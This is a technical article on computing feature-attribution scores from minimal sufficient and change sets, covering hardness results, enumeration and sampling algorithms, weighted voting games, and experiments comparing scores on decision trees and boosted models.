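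With copies of features, the new player from Aziz's proof can be used to count winning sets. Suppose each of the other n features is replaced with m copies, and all the features, including the new player, arrive at random times between 0 and 1. If the new player arrives at time t, each original feature has at least one copy present with probability 1 − (1 − t)ᵐ. The new player completes a winning set exactly when the original features represented by those copies win the original game. Its index is therefore a weighted sum of the numbers of winning sets of each size, with known weights that depend on m. Computing the index for n + 1 different values of m gives enough independent equations to solve for all of these numbers, so a fast way to compute the index would also give a fast way to count the winning sets.

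The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices are the same in a game and its dual, so they are just as hard to compute from the dual's list.

### Counting sufficient sets from change sets

Given a list of all the minimal change sets, counting the minimal sufficient sets means counting minimal hitting sets, which is #P-complete. This holds even if every change set is a pair, and the proof needs only one step beyond the result for vertex covers.

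Counting minimal vertex covers is at least as hard as counting all vertex covers, which is #P-complete. To see why, suppose we attach a new vertex v′ to each vertex v of a graph by a single edge. A minimal vertex cover of the new graph must contain v or v′ to cover the edge between them, but not both, because v′ would then be unnecessary. The original vertices in the cover must also cover all the original edges. Conversely, any vertex cover of the original graph becomes a minimal cover of the new one if we add v′ for each vertex v that it leaves out. The new graph therefore has exactly as many minimal vertex covers as the original graph has vertex covers.

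If the original graph is a single edge between vertices 1 and 2, the new pairs are {1,1′}, {1,2} and {2,2′}. The original vertex covers {1}, {2} and {1,2} correspond, in order, to the new minimal covers {1,2′}, {1′,2} and {1,2}. Computing the count for a single feature is also hard, because every minimal cover contains exactly one of v and v′, so adding their two Holler-Packel counts gives the total number of minimal covers.

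Other questions about such a list are much easier. A feature belongs to a minimal sufficient set exactly when it appears in one of the listed pairs, because a game and its dual have the same null features. A user can therefore see from the list which features matter and quickly find one minimal sufficient set, but may have no practical way to count them all.

Counting is fast for some lists with enough structure, such as β-acyclic families, for which Bergougnoux and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm. In such a family, the features can be removed one at a time so that, at each step, if two sets contain the next feature, what remains of one contains what remains of the other. Disjoint pairs meet this condition, but the three pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} do not, because whichever feature is removed first belongs to two pairs, and neither contains the other.

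For a trained model, there may be no list of either kind and no fast way to check whether a set wins. If the model can be any Boolean formula, checking that some feature values guarantee a "no" means checking that no setting of the other features makes the formula true, which is NP-hard. Biradar and colleagues assume a fast check exists and point out that the scores are hard to compute without one.

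### Why databases are easier

Weighted sums of minimal supports are often fast to compute for database queries. Bienvenu and colleagues prove this for every union of conjunctive queries, a common type of query that asks whether the database contains at least one of several patterns of facts. Their result is about data complexity, which measures how running time grows with the database while the query stays the same.

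A query with r conditions needs at most r facts to make it true, so every minimal support has at most r members and can be found by checking all sets of that size or smaller. For example, asking whether a customer has ordered a recalled product takes two facts, an order and a recall. A database of 1,000 facts has 500,500 non-empty sets of at most two facts, which a computer can easily check. The number of sets grows like the r-th power of the number of facts, where r is fixed by the query.

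The Shapley-Shubik index is #P-hard to compute for some simple queries of this type. Suppose the shop asks whether any customer who has complained has ordered a product under investigation, and treats the orders as always present. Each minimal support consists of one complaint and one investigation. Depending on who ordered what, these pairs can form any bipartite graph, so the hardness result for lists of pairs applies. The 1/size rule only requires counting the pairs that contain each fact.

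But the comparison depends on the orders always being present. Bienvenu and Figueira note that all known hardness proofs for the Shapley-Shubik index of unions of conjunctive queries rely on facts that are always present. Nobody knows whether the index is #P-hard for any single conjunctive query when the credit is divided among all facts.

Weighted sums also lose their advantage when the query is part of the input, because the query can then be long and r is no longer fixed. Bienvenu and colleagues show that computing weighted sums is #P-hard in this setting, even for queries whose conditions form a tree. The sums become easy again if each condition in such a query also refers to a different table of the database.

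### Listing every minimal hitting set

Listing the sets themselves takes at least as many steps as there are sets, so researchers measure the running time against N, the combined size of the input and the output. They tried for decades to find out whether an algorithm could list all the minimal hitting sets of any family in time polynomial in N. Bergougnoux and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the problem had been open for fifty years.

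Listing all the minimal hitting sets of a family of sets is equivalent to testing whether a given list of them is complete. If the test also produces a missing set when there is one, one can start with an empty list and add the sets it produces until none is missing. Conversely, one can test a list by running a listing algorithm. The list is incomplete if the algorithm produces a set that isn't on it, or runs longer than it would need if the list were complete.

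Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan published the best known test in 1996. Its running time is

N^O(log N / log log N),

which is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows, but very slowly. Ignoring constants and using logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about 4.6 when N is a million and 7.5 when N is a trillion.

*An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* (Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa, October 2026) proves that no polynomial algorithm exists if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This widely used assumption is that no algorithm can solve 3SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) steps, meaning that the exponent can't grow more slowly than n. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some true-or-false assignment satisfies a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the proof, and the three researchers then checked and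 rewrote it.

The proof turns a 3SAT problem into a question about a missing hitting set:

1. Divide the variables into k blocks, and create one element for each possible assignment to the variables in a block.
2. For each block, form the set of all its elements. For each condition, form the set of elements that make it true. A choice of one element per block hits all these sets exactly when it satisfies every condition.
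3. Some hitting sets take two elements from the same block, so they do not describe an assignment. To keep these under control, replace each set with many larger versions of itself. For a suitable number t, with 2t smaller than k, the versions are chosen so that any hitting set with two elements from one block contains a hitting set of at most 2t elements.
4. List all the minimal hitting sets with at most 2t elements by trying every possibility. Any minimal hitting set missing from this list has one element from each block and satisfies every condition.

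The list is therefore incomplete exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution. The families in this construction have size only 2 to the power of roughly n^(2/3), so a polynomial test would solve 3SAT faster than the hypothesis allows. More precisely, the hypothesis rules out any test that runs in time N^o(√(log N / log log N)). A gap remains between this bound and Fredman and Khachiyan's running time.

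It is not known whether the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP is enough. Kobayashi and colleagues explain that the usual kind of hardness proof would be difficult to find. Combined with Fredman and Khachiyan's test, such a proof would give quasi-polynomial algorithms for every problem in NP, which would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A proof without any assumption would be harder still, because it would also prove that P ≠ NP.

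*Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman--Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing* proves, without relying on any unproven assumption, that both algorithms Fredman and Khachiyan published in 1996 need more than polynomially many steps on some inputs. In practice, implementations have run much faster than the theoretical limits suggested.

Listing is also easier when the given sets are small. *Lower Bounds for Minimal-Transversal Enumeration of Bounded-Dimension Hypergraphs* (2026) notes that when every set has at most r members, for a fixed r, algorithms can find each new hitting set in time polynomial in the size of the input and the number already found. This includes the case where every set is a pair, for which counting is #P-complete. However, the paper also proves that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any algorithm that works for every r must have a running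 time in which the exponent on the number already found grows with r.

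## Algorithms that find, count and estimate minimal causes

The simplest way to find a single minimal cause is deletion, which goes through the features once and removes each one that the set can win without. In a monotone game, every subset of a losing set also loses, so each feature that was kept is still critical at the end, and one pass of n tests is enough.

In a game that isn't monotone, a single deletion pass can end before it reaches a minimal set. For example, a bank lends to anyone with a job, except people who have debts and no guarantor, and a set wins if it makes approval at least 70 per cent likely. The applicant has a job, debts and a guarantor. Removing the guarantor first lowers the probability to 0.5, so the guarantor goes back. The pass can then remove the debts but not the job, and it ends with {job, guarantor}. This set is not minimal, because the guarantor was critical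 only while the debts were fixed, and {job} alone gives 0.75.

### Testing a monotone model with two inputs

Confirming that a set is sufficient means ruling out every input that agrees with it but gets a different output. This takes a solver that can reason about a logical description of the model for most models, but only two predictions for a monotone classifier, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) sets out the two-prediction check, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes it step by step.

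The free features all have their lowest possible values in one of the two inputs and their highest in the other. Every other input with the same fixed values lies between these two, so its class lies between theirs. If both inputs have the original class, the fixed features are sufficient. Otherwise, at least one of them is a counterexample.

Suppose a course grade depends on a quiz (30 per cent), an exam (60 per cent) and homework (10 per cent), each marked from 0 to 10, and a B requires an average of at least 7 but below 9. A student with marks of 10, 8 and 5 averages 8.3. If the homework mark is free to vary, the average ranges from 7.8 to 8.8, so the grade stays a B and deletion can drop homework. Freeing the quiz as well would let the average fall to 4.8, and freeing the exam instead would let it fall to 3. Both are below 7, so the minimal sufficient set is {quiz, exam}.

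The search for a change set works in reverse, starting with every feature free and fixing them one at a time, as long as the two extreme inputs still have different classes. With homework fixed at 5 and the quiz at 10, the exam can still move the average between 3.5 and 9.5, so {exam} is a minimal change set. Either search needs about 2n predictions and no access to the classifier's internals. Yu and colleagues used such methods to calculate exact formal feature attributions for logistic regression models, which are monotone.

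### Listing both kinds of set together

Repeating deletion in different orders may keep producing the same sets. A more systematic method uses the duality between sufficient sets and change sets. Yu and colleagues adapted it from MARCO, an algorithm for finding contradictions among constraints. The program keeps a list of each kind of set, both empty at first, and repeats these steps:

1. Propose a minimal hitting set Y of the sufficient sets found so far, skipping any Y already on the list of change sets.
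2. Test whether altering the features in Y can reverse the output.
3. If it can, record Y as a change set.
4. If it can't, the features outside Y guarantee the output. Shrink them by deletion to a minimal sufficient set and record that.
5. Stop when there is no new Y to propose.

A change set recorded in step 3 is already minimal, because any proper subset of Y has no member in common with at least one known sufficient set, and changing only features outside a sufficient set can't reverse the output. A sufficient set recorded in step 4 is always new, because Y shares a member with every known sufficient set but none with this one.

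Both lists are complete when the loop stops. Suppose a minimal sufficient set X were missing. X contains none of the known sufficient sets, so each of them has a member outside X. The features outside X therefore include a minimal hitting set Y of the known sets. Y must already be on the list of change sets, because the loop stops only when there are no new hitting sets to propose. Altering Y then reverses the output while every feature in X stays fixed, which contradicts the sufficiency of X. The list of minimal sufficient sets is therefore complete. Every minimal change set is a minimal hitting set of the sets on that list, so the program has recorded all of those too.

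For the refused loan, with deletion always trying Age, Purpose, Credit and Bank in that order, the loop can run as follows:

| Round | Proposed set | Can altering it reverse the refusal? | Set recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ | no | sufficient set {Purpose, Credit, Bank} |
| 2 | {Purpose} | no | sufficient set {Age, Bank} |
| 3 | {Bank} | no | sufficient set {Age, Credit} |
| 4 | {Age, Purpose} | yes | change set {Age, Purpose} |
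| 5 | {Age, Credit} | yes | change set {Age, Credit} |
| 6 | {Age, Bank} | yes | change set {Age, Bank} |
| 7 | {Bank, Credit} | yes | change set {Bank, Credit} |

In round 3, both known sufficient sets contain Bank, so {Bank} is a hitting set. Changing Bank alone can't reverse the refusal, so Age, Purpose and Credit are sufficient together. Deletion then drops Purpose but has to keep Age and Credit.

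The run takes 17 tests, seven for the proposals and ten for deletion, which is one more than testing all 16 subsets. The method is more useful with more features. It needs at most one test per change set and n + 1 per sufficient set, so 30 features with 100 sets of each kind would take at most 3,200 tests, while testing every subset would take about a billion. Finding the proposals is extra work. The program uses a SAT solver, which looks for a true-or-false assignment that satisfies a list of conditions. Here the conditions are that Y must include at least one member of each known sufficient set and leave out at least one member of each known change set.

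Features can be positions in a word as well as columns in a table. In *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) treat each position as a feature and list the explanations for a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a word character by character and accepts or rejects it. One of their automata accepts "abcd" and "bccc" but rejects "accc". The minimal sufficient sets for the rejection are positions {1,2} and {1,4}, and the minimal change sets are {1} and {2,4}. The formal feature attribution is 1 for the first character, 1/2 for the second and fourth, and 0 for the third.

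### Stopping before the list is complete

MARCO is an anytime algorithm, meaning that one can stop it at any point and use what it has found. A natural estimate of a feature's formal feature attribution (FFA) is the proportion of the sufficient sets found so far that contain it. In the loan example, the estimates develop like this:

| Sufficient sets found | Age | Bank | Credit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
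| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 (all) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The estimate for Age starts at 0 only because Age was the first feature tested for deletion. If the order had been Purpose, Credit, Bank, Age, the first sufficient set would have been {Age, Bank}, and the first estimate for Age would have been 1. Features tested later are more likely to stay in the set. The sets found early are therefore not a random sample, and a margin of error can't be calculated from their number.

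If the search stops early, scores that are not divided by the total number of minimal causes are easier to interpret. Every recorded set is a minimal cause, so the Holler-Packel count, the Deegan-Packel score and the responsibility index can only rise as the list grows, and their values from an incomplete list are lower bounds on the true scores. An FFA estimate can rise or fall, because it is divided by the number of sets found, which also grows. Yu and colleagues found that their estimates quickly approached the exact values, but they leave open whether this happens in general.

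The program can also swap the roles and propose candidate sufficient sets, the kind FFA depends on, instead of change sets. Each proposal is then a minimal hitting set of the known change sets, and if it is not sufficient, the program records a new change set. Both versions end with the same two lists after the same number of rounds, because each round adds exactly one set, but they find the sets in a different order and their rounds take different amounts of time.

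When the program proposes change sets, the first proposals are small groups of features that the known sufficient sets have in common. The next sufficient set must exclude them, so the early sets are varied, which improves the estimates. Later, most proposals are real change sets and few rounds produce a sufficient set. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, found that proposing change sets gave better estimates at first, while proposing sufficient sets tended to finish the full list much sooner.

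The time it takes to shrink a set helps explain the second finding. Each successful deletion from a change set needs just one example of an input with a different output, whereas deletion from a sufficient set needs a proof that no such input exists, which usually takes a solver longer.

Their program therefore starts by proposing change sets and later switches to proposing sufficient sets. It looks at the last 50 sets of each kind and switches when either of two conditions holds:

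- The sufficient sets are on average at least twice as large as the change sets.
- The size of the newest change set is within 1 of the recent average for change sets.

The second condition is a sign that the sufficient sets found so far are varied enough that the change sets have settled at a similar size. The switch loses no information, because the solver's conditions on Y stay the same. The solver now looks for a Y that cannot be made larger instead of one that cannot be made smaller, and the features outside such a Y are a minimal hitting set of the known change sets. Working from the change sets alone would not help, since Yu and colleagues prove that computing FFA from them is still #P-hard.

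### Bounding the Shapley-Shubik index from part of the list

An incomplete list can also give upper and lower bounds on the Shapley-Shubik index. Martínez-Naredo and colleagues developed a method for computing these bounds in order to find which conditions are most responsible for a contradiction, but it works for any simple game. In the sufficiency game, a set wins if it contains a known sufficient set. It loses if it shares no member with some known change set, because altering that change set would then reverse the output. The coverage of the two lists is the fraction of all 2ⁿ sets that they show to be winning or losing.

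Suppose we know only the sufficient set {Age, Bank} and the change set {Bank, Credit} for the refused loan. The four sets that contain {Age, Bank} win, and the four subsets of {Age, Purpose} lose. The other eight sets are undecided, so the coverage is 0.5.

A feature's Shapley-Shubik index is the probability that it is pivotal, meaning that it completes a winning set when the features arrive in a random order. In the order Age, Purpose, Bank, Credit, we know that {Age, Purpose} loses and adding Bank makes it win, so Bank is pivotal. In the order Purpose, Credit, Age, Bank, we know only that {Purpose} loses and the full set wins, so any of the last three features could be pivotal.

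The lower bound for a feature is the proportion of orders in which it is certainly pivotal, and the upper bound is the proportion in which it could be pivotal. Going through all 24 orders gives the first row of this table. The second row adds the sufficient set {Age, Credit} and the change set {Age, Purpose}.

| Sets known | Coverage | Age | Bank | Credit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of each kind | 0.50 | 0–0.667 | 0.167–1 | 0–0.667 | 0–0.333 |
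| two of each kind | 0.81 | 0.25–0.667 | 0.167–0.333 | 0.167–0.333 | 0–0.25 |
| all | 1 | 0.417 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

With two sets of each kind, the bounds already show that Age scores at least as high as Purpose, but not yet that it scores higher than Bank.

Dividing the credit for each uncertain order among the candidates gives a single estimate. Martínez-Naredo and colleagues try three ways: equal shares, shares that double from each candidate to the next, and all the credit to the last candidate. The third gives the exact index of the game whose only minimal causes are the ones found so far. Unlike the other two, it never credits a null feature, because the last candidate always completes a known minimal cause.

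With many features, there are too many orders to check, so the program samples them. It checks each sampled order against the two lists instead of calling a solver. The intervals are guaranteed to contain the estimates a solver would have given for the same sampled orders, but those estimates still have the usual sampling error.

Calculating the coverage is itself #P-hard. The undecided sets correspond to the solutions of the conditions that MARCO gives its solver, so Martínez-Naredo and colleagues estimate their number with a program that approximately counts solutions. They tested 17 contradictory formulas for which they could find every minimal set. Often, 5 per cent of the minimal sets settled more than 80 per cent of all subsets. Equal shares gave the smallest errors at low coverage, doubling shares at medium coverage, and full credit to the last candidate at high coverage.

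They also tried 38 harder formulas, on which sampling with a solver had completed less than a fifth of its work after two hours. After an hour of listing, many of these formulas had nearly full coverage and short intervals. For several others, the program had found multiple minimal causes but few or no minimal causes of the dual game, so it could recognise many winning sets but hardly any losing ones, which left the intervals wide.

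### Tables for weighted voting games

An algorithm can count the minimal causes in a weighted voting game without listing them. *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* (Matsui and Matsui) covers such methods, including dynamic programming, which solves a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones.

The algorithm sorts the players from heaviest to lightest and adds them one by one to a table, which records how many sets of the players so far have each total weight below the quota. The last player added to a minimal cause is its lightest member. The other members' total must be below the quota, and adding the last player must raise it to the quota or above. Conversely, any set that meets these conditions is a minimal cause, because removing any other member would lower the total at least as much as removing the last one.

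For the game with quota 51 and weights 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15, the table is:

| Players so far | Total 0 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 50 | Minimal causes that the next player completes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

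Player 5 has a weight of 15, so it completes a minimal cause with any earlier set that weighs between 36 and 50. The last row shows three such sets, all weighing 50. The final column adds up to 5, the number of minimal causes in this game.

To get each player's Holler-Packel count, one can build a second table, working back from the last player, that records how many ways the later players can complete a minimal cause from each total. For player 3, the earlier players give totals of 0, 20 and 35, each in one way. Adding player 3 makes these 15, 35 and 50. Players 4 and 5 can't reach 51 from 15. They can reach it from 35 in one way, by both joining, and from 50 in two ways, since either is enough. Player 3's count is therefore 1 + 2 = 3. Each table has about nq entries, where q is the quota, so the counts for all players take about nq steps.

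The Deegan-Packel score also depends on the size of each cause, so the tables must keep track of how many members a set has. This makes them up to n times larger. Uno (2003), in *Efficient Computation of Power Indices for Weighted Majority Games*, reduced the running times for three indices, and *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) improved two of them further. Ignoring constant factors, the numbers of steps are:

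| Index | Before Uno | Uno, 2003 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | n²q | nq | n + q log q |
| Shapley-Shubik | n³q | n²q | nq log q |
| Deegan-Packel | n⁴q | n²q | no new result |

The 2025 paper leaves open whether its method also works for the Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel indices. Its running times don't include the extra time needed for arithmetic with very long numbers.

The tables are practical only if the quota is not too large. The Security Council game has 15 players and a quota of 39, so a table needs about 585 entries, compared with 32,768 subsets. For a company whose shareholders have billions of votes, the table would be impractically large. Dividing all the weights by a million and rounding would shrink it, but might change which sets win.

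Some explanations of classifiers are also weighted games. Suppose a model outputs yes when a weighted sum of its features reaches a threshold. For an input classified as yes, each feature's drop is the amount the sum would fall if that feature took its worst value. A set of features can reverse the decision exactly when its drops total more than the sum's margin over the threshold. The change game is therefore weighted, with the drops as weights. If the drops are moderately sized whole numbers, an algorithm can use a table to count the minimal change sets exactly.

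### Counting by subtraction in databases

Database queries allow exact counting too, as long as the number of facts in a minimal support is limited. Bienvenu and colleagues count the minimal supports of each size in the full database, then again without the fact being scored. The difference is the number of supports of that size that contain the fact. Multiplying each difference by the weight for its size and adding the results gives any weighted sum of minimal supports.

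For example, the shop's query about recalled products has three minimal supports, each consisting of an order and a recall. Removing the kettle recall leaves only one, so the kettle recall belongs to two supports of size 2 and scores 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 under the 1/size rule.

Bienvenu and colleagues also show how to get these counts from ordinary SQL queries, which a database system can run in parallel. These queries count matches, and one support can match in several ways. If the query asks for three links in a row, with repeats allowed, then the triangle of links a→b, b→c and c→a matches three times, because the path can start at any of its points. A single loop from a point to itself also satisfies the query, so three links that include a loop are not a minimal support. To handle both problems, the method splits the query into patterns of a fixed size, leaves out those that contain a smaller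 match, and divides each pattern's matches by the number of ways it can match the same facts.

### Sampling sets at random

Most trained models have neither a small table of weights nor a limit on the size of the causes. Biradar and colleagues suggest estimating the scores from random sets. To estimate Holler-Packel counts, the algorithm draws m sets, including each feature with probability 1/2. Whenever a set is a minimal cause, the algorithm adds 2 to the tally of each of its members. It then divides the tallies by m.

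A draw is a minimal cause containing feature i with probability |Mᵢ|/2ⁿ. Each such draw adds 2, so the expected result is |Mᵢ|/2ⁿ⁻¹, the version of the count that Biradar and colleagues use for change sets, and the estimate is unbiased. Adding 2/|S| instead of 2 for each minimal cause S gives an unbiased estimate of the Deegan-Packel score divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹.

Each draw adds between 0 and 2 to a tally. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded numbers, says that the estimate for one feature is off by at least ε with probability no greater than 2exp(−mε²/2). The probability that this happens for any of the n features is at most n times as large. To keep it below d, it is enough to draw

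m ≥ (2/ε²) log(2n/d)

sets, using the natural logarithm. For 30 features, an error of 0.01 and d = 0.05, this is about 142,000 sets.

Using the same draws for every feature also guarantees that feature j's estimate is at least as high as feature i's if every minimal cause that contains i also contains j. Null features always get an estimate of 0.

But the error bound is too loose to be much use for minimal causes. With 30 features, a feature that belongs to 10 minimal causes has a true value of 10/2²⁹, or about 1.9 in 100 million. An algorithm that made no draws and reported 0 would be well within 0.01 of this. If no minimal cause has more than three members, a feature can belong to at most 406 of them, so its value is below one in a million and reporting 0 always meets the guarantee.

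At d = 0.05, the formula requires about 4 × 10¹⁶ draws to make the permitted error as small as the value itself. Testing all of the roughly 1.07 billion subsets would give the exact answer with far less work.

The formula is pessimistic for rare events, but the method is still impractical under a more careful calculation. About one draw in 107 million is one of the feature's 10 causes. A typical error of 10 per cent requires about 100 such hits, and so about 10 billion draws, which is ten times the number of subsets. If all the causes are known to have at most three members, testing the 4,525 non-empty sets with up to three members is much better.

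Biradar and colleagues explain that sampling gives no unbiased estimate of the responsibility index, so they look for the smallest sampled set in which the feature is critical and report one divided by its size. This estimate is never too high, because such a set always contains a minimal cause that includes the feature. But it can easily be too low. With 30 features, only about four in a million random sets have three members or fewer, so the sample is likely to miss a small cause. The method guarantees only that sets smaller than the one found, in which the feature is critical, are probably a small fraction of all subsets, which is true of small sets anyway. Shrinking each sampled set by deletion, while keeping the feature being scored, would improve the estimate but would require more tests.

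### Sampling orders at random

Sampling works much better for the Shapley-Shubik index. The program draws random orders of the features, finds the pivotal feature in each, and reports how often each feature was pivotal. Martínez-Naredo and colleagues need nearly a million orders to estimate each feature's index to within 0.001 with 95 per cent probability. This number doesn't depend on how many features there are, because each order adds 0 or 1 to a feature's tally, and the variance of such a value is never greater than that of a fair coin toss.

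Since the game is monotone, the set changes from losing to winning only once as features are added in a given order. A binary search can find the pivotal feature, the one whose addition causes this change. With 30 features, this takes at most five tests per order.

An error of 0.001 is also small compared with typical Shapley-Shubik indices, which add up to 1 and so average 0.033 with 30 features. If {1,2} is the only minimal cause, either feature 1 or feature 2 is pivotal in every order, so each has an index of 1/2. But a random set is exactly {1,2} only about once in a billion draws, and each feature's Holler-Packel count divided by 2²⁹ is about 2 in a billion.

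Some Shapley-Shubik indices are tiny too. If there are 30 features and one of them is critical in only one set, which has 15 members, its index is about 4 in 10 billion. An estimate from randomly sampled orders would almost certainly be 0, although the feature is not null.

The Deegan-Packel score is also a Shapley value, of the game in which a set is worth the number of minimal causes it contains, so one could try to estimate it from random orders too. But the program would have to count the minimal causes each new feature completes, instead of just checking whether the set wins. That count can be very large, so a million orders would no longer guarantee an error of 0.001.

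## How the scores behave on trained models

When a model is small enough, a program can list every minimal cause of a prediction and compute the scores exactly. In 2021, Biradar and colleagues did this for the Adult-Income data set, which uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained a decision tree of depth 5 on about 30,000 records, and it classified about 84 per cent of new records correctly. They then used the change game to compute six scores for each of 1,000 randomly chosen test records.

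### Six scores on one decision tree

They compared the scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when no feature has a positive score in both. The averages over the 1,000 records were:

| | Responsibility | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Shapley-Shubik | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 0.93 | | | | |
| Deegan-Packel | 0.99 | 0.94 | | | |
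| Shapley-Shubik | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | | |
| Banzhaf | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.99 | |
| Johnston | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The average cosine similarity is above 0.9 for 12 of the 15 pairs of scores, and the other three pairs all involve the Holler-Packel count. But a high cosine similarity is weak evidence of agreement here, because none of the scores is negative and all six are 0 for the same null features. For one 49-year-old in the study, the cosine similarity between the responsibility and Shapley-Shubik indices is 0.89, even though seven features share a responsibility index of 1/2 while their Shapley-Shubik indices range from 0.066 to 0.243.

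Biradar and colleagues also checked whether changing the highest-scoring features could reverse the prediction, and whether holding them fixed would guarantee that the prediction stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of records for which each was true.

| Score | Top feature can reverse | Top two can reverse | Top three can reverse | Top three guarantee | Top five guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
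| Holler-Packel | 30.5 | 79.2 | 100 | 40.3 | 87.7 |
| Deegan-Packel | 87.9 | 98.7 | 100 | 85.8 | 100 |
| Responsibility | 98.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 80.4 | 98.4 |
| Shapley-Shubik, Banzhaf, Johnston (each) | 98.0 | 98.9 | 100 | 86.0 | 100 |
| Best possible choice | 98.0 | 100 | 100 | 86.2 | 100 |

For 98 per cent of the records, changing a single feature could reverse the prediction. Such a feature belongs to only one minimal change set, the one containing just that feature. Any feature in two larger minimal sets therefore has a higher Holler-Packel count, and a feature in three minimal sets of two features each has a higher Deegan-Packel score.

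The other four scores always rank a feature that can reverse the outcome alone above every feature that can't, so their top feature was certain to match the best possible choice, whatever the data. The Holler-Packel count lacks this guarantee. For 67.5 per cent of the records in the experiment, its top feature could not reverse the prediction alone, although another feature could.

The same weakness explains why the top three features by Holler-Packel count guaranteed the prediction for only 40.3 per cent of records. A sufficient set must include every feature that can reverse the outcome by itself, and the count often ranks these features low.

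### Why the two top features need not form a cause

The tree predicts that the 49-year-old earns more than $50,000. The published scores for this person match seven minimal change sets:

- {Age, Employment}
- {Age, Marital status}
- {Education, Capital gain}
- {Education, Relationship}
- {Marital status, Capital gain}
- {Capital gain, Weekly hours}
- {Age, Education, Occupation}

Capital gain has the highest Shapley-Shubik index (0.243), followed by Age (0.210). But changing only these two features cannot reverse the prediction, because none of the seven sets lies inside {Age, Capital gain}. Each scores highly because of the sets it forms with other features, and none of those sets contains both Age and Capital gain.

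Education comes third and completes the set {Education, Capital gain}. The top three features also include a member of every change set, so fixing them guarantees the prediction. Features that appear in many change sets are often good choices for a hitting set, which helps explain why the Shapley-Shubik index came so close to the best possible result for three features.

Under the responsibility index, seven features tie for first place. Biradar and colleagues broke ties by the order of the columns in the data, which put Age and Employment first, and these two happen to form a change set. The index's small lead for the top two features, 99.5 per cent against 98.9, comes from lucky tie-breaks like this one.

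The scores for a 35-year-old in the study match the same seven sets plus {Education, Marital status}. Marital status now belongs to three pairs, while Age belongs to two pairs and a set of three. The Deegan-Packel score ranks Marital status above Age, which Biradar and colleagues find more intuitive, but the Banzhaf and Johnston indices rank Age higher. Two of Marital status's partners, Education and Capital gain, can reverse the prediction without it, so Marital status is critical less often.

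### Formal feature attribution on tables of data

In 2023, Yu and colleagues tested formal feature attribution (FFA), which scores a feature by the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain it. They trained boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, on 11 tabular data sets with up to 15 features. Each model had 25 trees of depth 3 per class. They computed exact FFA values for every test record and compared them with SHAP and LIME scores, ignoring minus signs and rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1.

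A method's error is the sum of its differences from FFA over all features. The average error ranged from 1.40 to 4.76 for SHAP and from 1.39 to 5.13 for LIME, depending on the data set. These numbers are hard to interpret because FFA values add up to the average size of a minimal sufficient set, while SHAP and LIME scores do not, so a method could rank the features in exactly the same order as FFA and still have a large error.

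Kendall's tau avoids this problem by comparing only the order of the features. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. The published values average 0.02 for SHAP and 0.00 for LIME over the 11 data sets. Yu and colleagues found similar results for models that predict which code changes will introduce bugs. For 500 changes from each of two software projects, tau was between −0.13 and 0.05.

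SHAP and LIME rank features very differently from FFA, but this makes them wrong only if FFA is the right standard. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this condition in their conclusion.

One of their own examples gives a reason to doubt it. For a defendant whom a model predicts will reoffend within two years, the feature with the highest FFA is "Asian", whose value is "no". The data have a separate column for each ethnic group, and the defendant's value for "African American" is "yes". FFA lets these columns vary independently, so some of the importance of "Asian" may come from inputs that put a defendant in both groups, which no record in the data would do.

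Yu and colleagues also found that weighting each sufficient set by 1/size made almost no difference after rescaling. But in the Adult-Income study, the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel scores often had different top features. This is probably because Yu and colleagues' sufficient sets for each prediction had similar sizes, while the Adult-Income change sets often included single features alongside larger sets.

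### Images and time limits

With more features, listing every set takes much longer. Yu and colleagues shrank handwritten-digit images and chest X-rays to 10 by 10 pixels so they could compute exact FFA values for 15 images from each of three data sets. They checked how well a partial list reproduced the exact ranking, and the table gives Kendall's tau between the two rankings.

| Images | LIME | SHAP | FFA after 10 seconds | FFA after 20 minutes |
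|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 3 | −0.15 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

SHAP and LIME each took less than a second per image. On the digits, the ranking after 10 seconds was barely closer to exact FFA than SHAP's, but its error was much smaller (4.2 to 5.7, compared with 8.3 to 10.1 for SHAP).

For full-size images of 784 pixels, Yu and colleagues used the FFA values after two hours as the reference. Tau between the one-hour values and this reference was between 0.87 and 0.92. This comparison is less informative than one with exact values, because the sets found in the first hour also count towards the two-hour result.

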